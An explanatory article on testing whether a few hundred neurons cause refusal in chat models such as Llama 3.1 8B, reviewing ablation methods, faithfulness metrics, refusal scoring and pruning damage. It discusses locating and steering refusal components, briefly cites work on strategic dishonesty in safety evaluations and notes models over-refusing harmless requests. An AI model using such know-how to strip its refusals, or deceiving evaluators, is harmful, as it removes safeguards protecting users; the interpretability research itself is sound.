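# Testing whether a small component causes refusal in a large language model: why ablating everything else fails, and what is done instead

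## What refusal is, and what it means to ablate part of a model

A chat model refuses when it declines a request, writing something like "I can't help with that" instead of what the user asked for. Developers train models to do this mainly to keep them from assisting with harmful projects. Researchers have looked for the parts of a model that produce refusal, and some report that there are few. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, trace refusal to 0.1% of a model's neurons, or a few hundred in a model with eight billion parameters.

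The most direct way to test whether a few hundred neurons make a model refuse is to disable everything else and see whether the model still refuses. Another way is to disable only those neurons and see whether it stops refusing. For either test, the experimenter first has to define "disable" and "everything else", and decide how to recognise a refusal in the output.

### Neurons, heads and the residual stream

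A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. Higher logits mean higher probabilities. The model picks the next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each round is one forward pass, so a refusal of forty tokens takes forty passes.

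Within a pass, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. Each layer in turn reads this vector and adds something to it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Each layer adds to it through attention heads and a feed-forward part called the MLP. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones; without them, the model would have to process each token by itself. The MLP works on each token separately. It computes thousands of intermediate numbers, each the activation of one neuron, and turns them back into a vector for the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into logits.

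Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, is a common subject for experiments on refusal. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the 8B design as having 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 neurons. That makes 458,752 neurons in total. A component is any part of the model that an experimenter can intervene on. A circuit is a small set of components, or of connections between them, proposed as the cause of a behaviour, and its complement is everything else in the model. If the circuit is 0.1% of the neurons, it has about 459 and its complement has about 458,293. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience*, a web article on the method of Herring and colleagues, plots 200 refusal neurons from this model, or 0.044% of the total.

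What "everything else" means depends on the units used to describe the circuit. For a circuit of neurons, it means the other neurons, and the attention heads keep working as before unless the experimenter includes them too. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and left all the MLPs running. Researchers can also count neurons differently. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) count the same neuron at two tokens as two members of a circuit, whereas Herring and colleagues count it once.

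A component can also be a direction in the residual stream. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted a model's average residual stream on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. They found that this "refusal direction" controlled refusal in 13 chat models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later found that different kinds of refusal yield different directions.

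### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Several values fit this description, and the choice among them changes what the ablation removes.

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which is simple but crude. Suppose a neuron's activation is always close to 3 and varies between 2.8 and 3.2 depending on the text. Setting it to zero removes both the variation, which was the informative part, and the steady 3 that later layers depend on. Wang and colleagues object to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and gave noisy results in their experiments.

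Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This deletes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues studied unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should complete with "Mary". They took their averages over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. A head that normally passes on "Mary" then still carries the information that a name belongs there, but not which name. They did not average over the original sentences because one name appears twice in each of them, and the average would have preserved that repetition, which is a clue to the answer.

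The choice of requests to average over matters for refusal too. Averaging over only harmful requests would preserve the information that a request is harmful, while including harmless requests would blur that information and keep what all the requests share, such as a user asking an assistant for something.

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it has when the model runs on one other input. Like the mean, this replacement preserves what the two inputs have in common, but it is also a value the model actually produces on some text, which the mean is not. The drawback is that it brings in details specific to that text, such as a different name. Copying an activation from one run into another in this way is also called activation patching.

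The choice of ablation method can change which components count as part of the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give an example from a tiny model that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in the model supplies only the token positions, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves that information intact, so the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, so the connection has to be included in the circuit. Miller et al. conclude that the ablation method partly determines the task. An experimenter who wants a circuit to include the components that recognise that a name comes next should use zero ablation, while one who takes that recognition for granted should use mean ablation.

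### Faithfulness and completeness

Complement ablation is the test that disables everything outside the circuit. Arora and colleagues score it with two ratios, following earlier work. Both need a number *m* that measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour on an input *x*. For a sentence that begins "The parents", *m* can be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The ratios are:

Faithfulness = E[*m*(C, *x*) − *m*(∅, *x*)] / E[*m*(M, *x*) − *m*(∅, *x*)]

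Completeness = E[*m*(K, *x*) − *m*(∅, *x*)] / E[*m*(M, *x*) − *m*(∅, *x*)]

E is the average over the test inputs. M is the intact model, C is the model with the circuit's complement ablated, K is the model with the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with both ablated. Subtracting the score of ∅ sets the zero point of the scale.

Suppose the intact model scores 4.5 on average and the fully ablated one scores 0.5. If the model scores 4.1 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is (4.1 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.9. If it scores 0.9 with the circuit ablated, completeness is (0.9 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so, confusingly, a lower completeness score means a more complete circuit. High faithfulness is evidence that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and low completeness is evidence that it is necessary. For verb agreement,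 Arora and colleagues come close to both perfect scores with a circuit of around 200 neurons.

Faithfulness scores depend on which kind of ablation is used. When Miller and colleagues re-tested the circuit for Mary and John by ablating whole heads, resample ablation gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation.

Herring and colleagues do not report either ratio for their refusal neurons. They write that standard faithfulness metrics "do not apply directly" because they select neurons by raw differences in activation, not by each neuron's estimated effect on the output. That seems a weak reason, since the formulas work for any set of neurons, but *m* is a harder problem.

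### How refusal differs from a one-word task

In the verb task, the experimenter knows the right and wrong verbs, and a single forward pass shows which one the model gives a higher probability. The right verb depends almost entirely on whether the subject is singular or plural.

Refusal depends on what the request means. Joad and colleagues describe a case in which removing the words that marked a request as criminal, while keeping its structure, changed the response from a safety refusal to a request for clarification. Refusal therefore requires interpreting what the user wants, which presumably involves much of the network.

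It also takes many tokens. In ten sample refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traces token by token, "sorry" is the third token, and the word that begins the actual refusal, such as "cannot", is the seventh. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in a multilingual model, a push towards refusal in an early layer faded before it reached the output when the experimenters applied it in one forward pass, but produced refusals when they repeated it at every generated token.

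There is no single correct refusal. Models decline because a request is harmful, because they can't do the task (drawing a picture, for instance), or because the question is too incomplete to answer. Joad and colleagues sort their test prompts along these lines and add a group for harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. The wording also varies, from a flat "I cannot" to a polite change of subject.

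### Three ways to measure refusal

The measure that takes the least compute is a first-token refusal score. Many chat models begin their refusals in only one or two ways, so the probabilities for the first token of the reply indicate whether the model will refuse. Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of a model's typical refusal openings to get P, and take log P − log(1 − P), which is positive when those openings are more likely than all others together. For Llama 3 the only opening on their list is "I", as in "I cannot". Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, use a similar score, the average logit of a few refusal tokens such as "Sorry" minus the average logit of a few compliance tokens such as "Sure". The sign of this difference matched the text the model went on to write on 94–100% of harmful prompts in three model families.

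This measure is convenient because it needs only one forward pass and yields one number, which can serve as *m* in the formulas above. It turns refusal back into a one-word task, so it is only as reliable as the link between the first word and the rest of the response. That link is strong in Llama 3.1 8B. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) finds that "I" opens the large majority of the model's refusals and almost none of its compliant answers, which tend to begin with "The" or "To". But an ablated model may not keep to that pattern, and many ordinary sentences also start with "I".

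In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the first word doesn't show whether the model will refuse. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, sampled replies to harmful requests from two such models and found that the vast majority opened with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. The outcome may still be settled early. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied one of the two models on prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and found that the first full sentence of reasoning largely determined the outcome.

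Keyword matching looks for refusal phrases in the text a model generates. Arditi and colleagues let the model write up to 512 tokens and count the reply as a refusal if any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", appears anywhere in it. They show that this can miscount in both directions, because a model can open with "I cannot" and then supply the harmful content, or avoid all twelve phrases and still give nothing harmful. The method also relies on stock phrases, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes that base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, don't reliably produce them.

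Damaged text is a more serious problem for ablation experiments. Herring and colleagues compared their method with one that adds a vector to the residual stream. At full strength, the added vector made Qwen2.5-72B repeat itself heavily, and the keyword classifier scored 98% of its replies as refusals, compared with 65.7% for the intact model. The classifier can also make the opposite error, because it counts gibberish without a stock phrase as compliance.

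A judge model is a second language model that reads the reply and labels it. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing chatbots, distinguishes classifiers trained only to detect refusals from general-purpose models that follow written instructions. Joad and colleagues checked a classifier, WildGuard, against three human annotators on 450 replies. Where the annotators agreed, WildGuard gave the same label 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for keyword matching. The annotators disagreed on about 11% of the replies, typically ones that gave partial help. In one such reply, to a user asking how to get rid of bed bugs, the model said that it couldn't give specific pest control advice, then offered general information.

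A judge's verdict on such replies depends on its instructions. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) has its judge count a reply that offers a safe alternative as a refusal. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tells its judge not to count a reply as a refusal if it declines the core request but still gives alternatives or general advice. Refusal rates from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, even if both judges follow their instructions perfectly.

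Llama Guard, which Arditi and colleagues use alongside their keywords, classifies replies as safe or unsafe rather than as refusal or compliance, and it will usually label an incoherent reply as safe. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* has its judge label each reply as refusal, compliance or "unusable". When most of a model's neurons are ablated, most of its replies may be unusable.

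## Tasks on which keeping only the circuit works

Complement ablation works best on tasks where the model only has to supply the next word. The most studied case is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2022, which completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, each only at particular words in the sentence. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output.

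In the intact model, the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average. With everything outside the circuit set to its average over the three-name sentences, the difference fell by 0.46, which left 87% of the original. (This percentage is a simpler measure than the faithfulness ratio above, because it doesn't subtract the score of a fully ablated model.)

All the MLPs were still running alongside the 26 heads, and when Wang and colleagues disabled every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. Ablating all three of the main name-copying heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A circuit can therefore be faithful and still leave out components that the model is able to use. To check for this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the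 resulting scores. The scores stayed close when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal made the scores differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference of 3.56.

### Verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

The neuron-level result of Arora and colleagues is closer to what a test of refusal neurons would need, because it concerns a few hundred neurons in a model with eight billion parameters. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, without chat training, and a set of unfinished sentences from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The sentences come in four types:

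- "The parents" (*are*, not *is*)
- "The athlete that the managers" (*like*, not *likes*)
- "The athlete that the managers like" (*does*, not *do*)
- "The secretaries near the cars" (*have*, not *has*)

Each sentence is paired with one that differs only in whether the subject of the missing verb is singular or plural, such as "The parent" for "The parents". For each type, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to choose the neurons and another 40 to test them. The score *m* is again the difference between the two verb logits.

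They chose neurons by estimating how much each one contributes to the score, using a method called relevance patching. For each neuron, they took the difference between its activation on a sentence and on that sentence's partner, and multiplied it by the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the activation changes. They computed the gradient in a simplified copy of the model, with the nonlinear operations frozen at their current values. This estimates every neuron's contribution at once, which avoids ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one. *RelP* (2025) also tested the method on verb agreement and found that it picked more faithful neuron circuits than integrated gradients, an older method.

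Arora and colleagues then kept the highest-ranked neurons, set all the others to their averages, and measured faithfulness and completeness on the held-out sentences, using the intact model's real nonlinear operations. With about 200 neurons, they reached near-perfect scores, averaged over the four types. They count a neuron separately at each token, so a five-word sentence has about 2.3 million candidates, and the circuit contains less than 0.01% of them.

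The neurons' locations and responses also fit the task. In a larger circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the neurons at the subject and the word after it are mostly in the middle layers and respond to singular or plural nouns. One of them fires on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the important neurons are in the final layers, and many are associated with verb forms. This pattern fits a model that first detects whether the subject is singular or plural and later uses that to choose a verb, so the circuit probably isn't an artifact of the scoring.

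How small a circuit looks depends partly on what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the performance of Pythia-70M, a model more than 100 times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B. But they counted each coordinate of the residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs as a neuron, whereas Arora and colleagues counted the hidden units inside the MLPs. In Llama, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs.

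### What kept running

Arora and colleagues ablated only neurons outside the set of 200, so the word embeddings, attention heads, normalisation steps and residual stream still worked as usual and helped produce the right verb. The paper doesn't say this in one sentence, but it follows from the definitions.

Most importantly, the attention heads could still carry information about the word "secretaries" to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the verb. Each ablated neuron also kept sending its average activation to the residual stream, so later layers received something close to their normal input.

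The earliest layers may have been exempt too. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 on, because early components tend to respond to specific words, and the test sentences contain words that the sentences used to find the circuit do not. Arora and colleagues build on the same code but don't say whether they made the same exception. If they did, up to another 28,672 neurons were working normally at every token. The finding that 200 neurons in the later layers control the choice of verb would still stand, but the claim that 200 neurons are enough would be considerably weaker.

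### A calculation with invented logits

The invented logits below show how the faithfulness score combines results from two sentences. The circuit does too little on one sentence and too much on the other.

| Sentence | Model | Right verb | Wrong verb | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The parents" | Intact | 15.0 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| "The parents" | Only the circuit working | 14.1 | 10.7 | 3.4 |
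| "The parents" | All neurons ablated | 12.6 | 12.4 | 0.2 |
| "The secretaries near the cars" | Intact | 13.2 | 12.5 | 0.7 |
| "The secretaries near the cars" | Only the circuit working | 13.4 | 12.2 | 1.2 |
| "The secretaries near the cars" | All neurons ablated | 12.7 | 12.5 | 0.2 |

The average difference is 2.35 for the intact model, 2.30 for the circuit and 0.20 for the fully ablated model. Faithfulness is (2.30 − 0.20) / (2.35 − 0.20) = 0.98, which looks almost perfect.

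The ratio is 3.2 / 3.8 = 0.84 for the first sentence and 1.0 / 0.5 = 2.0 for the second, which average to 1.42. Neither ratio is close to the overall score of 0.98, which is good because the two errors nearly cancel.

The same problem occurs with real circuits. When Miller and colleagues re-tested the Mary-and-John circuit, averaging the percentages for individual sentences gave substantially higher scores than dividing the circuit's average by the model's. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many of the individual sentences, whose scores varied widely, with a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent.

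### How the procedure changes the score

Averaging is only one of the decisions that an experimenter has to make. Miller and colleagues list six others:

- the size of the units, such as whole heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate a unit, one of its connections, or a whole path from input to output
- the replacement value
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
- whether to start from a normal run and remove information, or start from a run on an altered input and restore it
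- whether to ablate the circuit or its complement

They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same choices.

For the Mary-and-John circuit, different choices moved the score from the original 87% to above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the whole model does, and a score below 0% means it favours "John". Ablating connections instead of whole heads, and only at the tokens the circuit specifies, was one of the procedures that gave a median well above 100%. This is awkward because Miller and colleagues consider that procedure the best match for what Wang and colleagues proposed. Averaging over more sentences also gave higher scores.

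The clearest reversal is in a circuit for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, in the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the model scored about that when Miller and colleagues set every component to its average. With resample ablation of everything outside the circuit, accuracy was 0%, dramatically lower than with mean ablation. The replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so the supposedly disabled components were supplying a wrong answer. (The researchers who proposed this circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, and didn't claim to have found every component involved, so the zero doesn't refute them.)

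### Missing information and misleading information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give a general explanation of what went wrong with the athletes. Replacing an activation can do damage by deleting information that later layers needed, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The model may then treat the input as a different one, or later layers may receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and respond incoherently.

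Their remedy is to replace the component with whichever constant does the least harm:

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises E[*L*(M(*x*, *a*), M(*x*))]

Here M(*x*) is the intact model's prediction for input *x*, M(*x*, *a*) is its prediction with the component fixed at *a*, and *L* measures how far apart the two predictions are. In practice, Li and Janson start with *a* at the component's average and adjust it by gradient descent.

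Because *a*\* is the same for every input, it carries no information about any particular one. It also does no more damage than any other replacement that is independent of the input. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do less damage than *a*\*, the best constant. Resample ablation with unrelated inputs draws a constant at random each time, so its expected damage is an average over constants and can't be lower than the damage from *a*\*. Any extra damage from these methods must therefore come from spoofing.

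Li and Janson ablated single heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. So about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation on this task typically came from inserting a misleading value.

Whole circuits gave a similar result. With 1,000 connections left intact, the best circuit under optimal ablation had an error, relative to the full model, 62% lower than the best one under mean ablation. The ablation method also affected how the original hand-built circuit compared with circuits found by computer search. Under the other methods, the search found circuits with fewer connections and an error 84–85% lower than the hand-built circuit's. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had an error only 29% lower.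 Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation, their method, because Wang and colleagues had built the circuit from a detailed study of what each head does.

Optimal ablation is a lenient test, however, because it fixes the rest of the model at the constants that give the best performance. If every test input has the same right answer, those constants can produce it without any contribution from the circuit. The Mary and John sentences rule this out because the right name changes from one sentence to the next, but a test set made up only of requests that a model refuses would not.

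### Does it work in larger models?

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) tested complement ablation on CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. This helps show whether the method breaks down as models grow. The model had to evaluate logical expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)" and answer "True" or "False".

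Bhaskar and colleagues' circuits consist of connections between heads and MLPs. Each connection has an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. At 1, it carries its normal signal, and at 0, it carries the signal from a partner expression with a different answer. The researchers trained these weights to keep the output close to the full model's while pushing as many as possible to 0, then rounded each weight to 0 or 1.

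The circuit kept 1,041 of the model's 3,872,820 connections, about 0.03%. It answered 79.25% of the test expressions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. This version of the test is demanding because the disabled connections carry evidence for the wrong answer. However, the circuit agreed with the full model on only 90% of the expressions, so the match was less close than the two accuracies suggest.

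The circuit also worked less well in another prompt format. It was found using prompts that gave an instruction. When the prompt contained three solved examples instead, the full model's accuracy rose to 89.25% and the circuit's fell to 74.5%, even though the logic was the same. A second circuit, found using prompts with the solved examples, reached 87.25% on that format with 1,464 connections.

This experiment shows that complement ablation doesn't fail just because a model is large. It doesn't show that a 13-billion-parameter model can run on a thousand neurons, because the circuit is a small set of connections between units. Each MLP counts as one unit, and all the neurons inside it keep computing. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* supports the same conclusion about size. It used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination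 of a few active features. On one task, a circuit with fewer than 20 features reached 95% faithfulness.

Bhaskar and colleagues caution that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent how the full model works. Separately, a small circuit can pass a faithfulness test by accident, even in a larger model.

### What the successful tests have in common

In all of these tests, the model only has to give a very short answer. When the score is a difference between two logits, the model doesn't even have to produce a sensible word. An ablated model could rank "banana" above both "are" and "is" and still get a perfect score, as long as the gap between the two verbs was right. The model also doesn't have to continue from its own output, so a small error at one token can't lead to a larger one at the next.

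Most of the tests also rely on paired inputs that match word for word except in one or two places. The pair defines the behaviour, because the circuit has to explain whatever changes between, for example, "The parent" and "The parents". The matching also lets researchers swap activations between the sentences at corresponding words. Li and Janson note that suitable pairs may be difficult or impossible to construct for more general behaviours.

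The components can be chosen without sentence pairs. Arora and colleagues repeated their experiment without giving the ranking method the partner sentences, and hidden neurons still gave much smaller circuits than the alternatives, but they still scored the result by comparing the two verb forms. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which studies a model built as a testbed for interpretability, drops the comparison but still scores only the probability of one token, such as "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". In 14 of 15 additional examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

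The averages also preserve much of the information the task needs. Marks and colleagues average each component separately at each position, over sentences built on the same template. As with the names in the Mary-and-John sentences, the replacement at "parents" keeps the word's grammatical role but not its number. Marks and colleagues describe the fully ablated model as having information about the task but not about the specific input.

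The verb agreement result may not depend entirely on mean ablation. Arora and colleagues also tried zero ablation, in the version without pairs, and circuits made of hidden neurons were again the smallest of all the units they compared. The attention heads were still running in that test, and with mean ablation the rest of the model also supplies the grammar and the context, so the 200 neurons only have to add whether the subject is singular or plural.

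## Why the same test fails for refusal in a large model

Refusal depends on far more of the rest of the model than verb agreement does. The model has to process the request, identify what the user wants and generate a reply of several dozen words. Ablating everything outside the circuit damages all of these abilities at once. If the ablated model doesn't refuse, the circuit may be the wrong one, or the model may no longer be able to do anything.

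Few researchers have published results from this test on refusal, and Herring and colleagues didn't run it on their neurons. The closest case is in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which demonstrates its software on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model.

### A refusal circuit tested by itself

The model had to answer "No" to harmful requests and "Yes" to harmless ones, so Seth and colleagues could score refusal as the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes". Their circuit contained 256 of the model's 364 units, where a unit is one attention head or one whole MLP. They tested the circuit on harmful requests in two ways.

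In one test, researchers replaced the signals from outside the circuit with signals from a paired harmless request. The model kept 85% of the normal gap between its scores on harmful and harmless requests. In the other test, they set the remaining 108 units to zero, and the score dropped to −1.55. That is −2.61 on a scale where the intact model scores 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones.

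Taken literally, −2.61 would mean that the circuit pushes the model strongly towards compliance, which is hard to believe given the 85%. Seth and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of the surrounding computation. That seems right, although the tests also differed in that one changed single connections and the other changed whole units.

The reversal also occurs outside refusal. On the Mary-and-John task in Llama 3.2 1B, Seth and colleagues kept 70% of about 1.18 million small units and zeroed the rest. The score fell from 1.69 to −0.57, so the ablated model favoured the wrong name. A circuit of the same size, chosen with a more careful estimate of each unit's importance, had a faithfulness of only 0.24.

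These were mild versions of the test, since 70% of the units kept running and the answer was a single word. Testing a circuit of 0.1% of the neurons would leave only those neurons running, and the model would have to write out the refusal.

The test can also succeed under mild conditions. Using the same requests, Seth and colleagues trained a mask to switch units off while keeping the answers correct. With 30,106 of 43,008 units on, the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.87 when intact. But the training selected units that work well when the others are off, and the intact model may not rely on them in the same way.

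### What the circuit loses

On Llama 3.1 8B, the test would leave 459 refusal neurons intact and ablate the rest. In the two models where Herring and colleagues counted, at least 90% of the top refusal neurons were in the last quarter of the layers. By that point in the intact model, the earlier layers have combined the words of the request into some representation of what the user wants. Complement ablation holds nearly every neuron in those earlier layers at its average, whatever the user typed.

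If the experimenter leaves the attention heads on, they still move information from word to word, but they work from vectors that lack what the ablated neurons would have added. The refusal neurons might therefore receive traces of a word like "explosives" but nothing that distinguishes a request for instructions from a question about the history of mining. A neuron that causes refusal in the intact model could stay inactive because it lacks its usual input.

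Even if the component still fires and raises the probability of "I" or "Sorry", the model has to finish the sentence, which the verb test did not require. If an ablated model picked a sensible next token 90% of the time, independently at each step, only 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, of its forty-token replies would be sensible throughout. The true figure would probably be lower, because the model's mistakes become part of the text it reads at the next step.

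Some researchers get around the missing input by leaving much of the model intact. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests a circuit of neurons for arithmetic without ablating any attention head or any neuron in the first 16 layers. This is a reasonable test of whether certain late neurons can finish a calculation that the rest of the model has prepared, but it can't show that they do the calculation by themselves.

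A separate problem with the study's faithfulness scale is that the fully ablated model has no working heads, while the circuit is tested with all of them on. An empty circuit could therefore score above zero because of the heads and the early layers.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) defines sufficiency less strictly. A circuit is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when added to some minimal subnetwork, which may be empty. For refusal, the minimal subnetwork would have to include the components the model needs to read requests and write English. It is far from clear which components those are, and many of them presumably also serve other tasks.

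### Errors that grow from layer to layer

A neuron's average activation can be a value it almost never takes. If a neuron's activation is 0 at 99 tokens out of 100 and 10 at the other, its average is 0.1. Fixing one neuron at 0.1 probably does little harm, but in Llama 3.1 8B the test fixes all 458,293 neurons outside the component at their averages at once. Each layer then receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

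*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges this objection to mean ablation, and adds that the method's effect on the score is hard to predict and that it deletes variation the model may need. The paper uses mean ablation anyway, having found part of a stricter test much harder to pass.

Experiments that remove whole layers show how the damage adds up. Researchers usually measure the damage with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

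*No Free Swap* (2026) finds that removing any one of three selected layers from the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium raises perplexity by 5.1% to 6.5%. Removing all three raises it by 22.3%, more than the sum of the separate increases, which is about 17%. According to the paper, this is because each removal changes the input that later layers depend on, so the next removal raises perplexity more.

Some layers pass a disturbance on without enlarging it. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) tested 31 of the 32 layers in LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, and found that skipping any one of 21 of them raises perplexity by less than 0.5. The most dispensable layer changes the relative size of a disturbance by a factor of only 1.04. But removing four well-chosen layers raises perplexity to 7.9, and removing eight raises it to 14.2. A large model can tolerate some damage, but complement ablation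 interferes with every layer at once.

Normalisation adds to the distortion. Before each attention and MLP step, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length. This normally keeps the numbers in a workable range, but after ablation it magnifies whatever is left.

Suppose the stream at one token has a length of 20, and a signal that the request is harmful has a length of 2. If ablation shrinks the stream to 4 and leaves the signal unchanged, the signal rises from a tenth of the stream's length to half. After rescaling, the later layers receive the signal at five times its normal strength. An error of length 2 grows by the same factor.

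Mean ablation should shrink the residual stream less than zero ablation does, because it keeps the constant part of each activation. It still shrinks the stream somewhat, because the average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than their average length.

### How much a model can lose

Research on pruning, which removes parts of a model so that it needs fewer resources to run, gives a rough idea of how much can be removed before the model's language breaks down. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) set rows of weight matrices to zero without any retraining. Each row produces one number, so zeroing a row is roughly like zeroing a neuron, except that some of the rows are in attention layers rather than MLP layers. The table gives the perplexity of Llama 3.2 3B as they removed more rows, either at random or starting with the rows estimated to be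 least important.

| Rows removed | Random rows | Least important rows first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 5% | 419 | 18.2 |
| 10% | 7,085 | 33.9 |
| 30% | 102,000 | 599 |
| 50% | 420,000 | 2,557 |
| 90% | 4,270,000 | 32,100 |

Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Llama 3.2 3B has a higher perplexity than that when half its rows are removed at random. Even in the larger Llama 3.1 8B, removing 30% of the rows at random raised perplexity to 762,000. The best of the selection methods that Eswar and colleagues ranked across all five of their models kept it to 66.

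Complement ablation of refusal neurons can use averages instead of zeros and leave attention running, which should make it less damaging than this. But it disables 99.9% of the neurons, and the remaining 0.1% were chosen for their link to refusal, without considering whether the model can write without the others.

This kind of damage harms written answers more than one-word answers. When Seth and colleagues removed 30% of the heads and MLPs from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, using a standard importance estimate to choose them, perplexity rose from 11 to 94, but accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions didn't fall. Removing the same share at random raised perplexity to 340,000.

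*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Removing certain single layers sharply reduced scores on maths word problems and programming tasks, which require the model to write out a solution, but scores on classification tests held up relatively well. A model with everything outside a circuit ablated could therefore pass a one-word test even if it can no longer write a sentence.

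### Single weights and small groups of neurons

In some models, removing a tiny part is enough to break the whole model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set a single weight of Mistral-7B to zero. Perplexity rose to infinity, and accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, about chance. In OLMo-7B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on the same questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The OLMo-7B result is another case where a multiple-choice score doesn't reflect most of the damage to the model's language.

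These weights are in the matrices that map neuron activations back to the residual stream. Each weight multiplies one neuron's activation, so zeroing that neuron would also remove that weight's contribution.

Some models have not shown such a weak point. Subramanian and colleagues took the damaging weights from earlier work, which had found them by the unusually large activations they produce. In five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they instead zeroed the two largest weights, with little effect. Either these models lack such damaging weights, or size is a poor way to find them.

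The number of neurons needed for a collapse also varies. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) searched for critical neurons in models that take both images and text. Masking five neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B was enough to make it output only end-of-sentence tokens. InstructBLIP, a model of similar size, needed at least 1,200. By contrast, *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports only a moderate rise in perplexity from masking 1,000 neurons at random.

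A random sample of 1,000 neurons will usually miss a handful of critical ones, but the complement of a refusal circuit will almost certainly include them. If Llama 3.1 8B had five such neurons, the chance that a random circuit of 459 neurons contained all five would be about 0.001^5, or one in a million billion.

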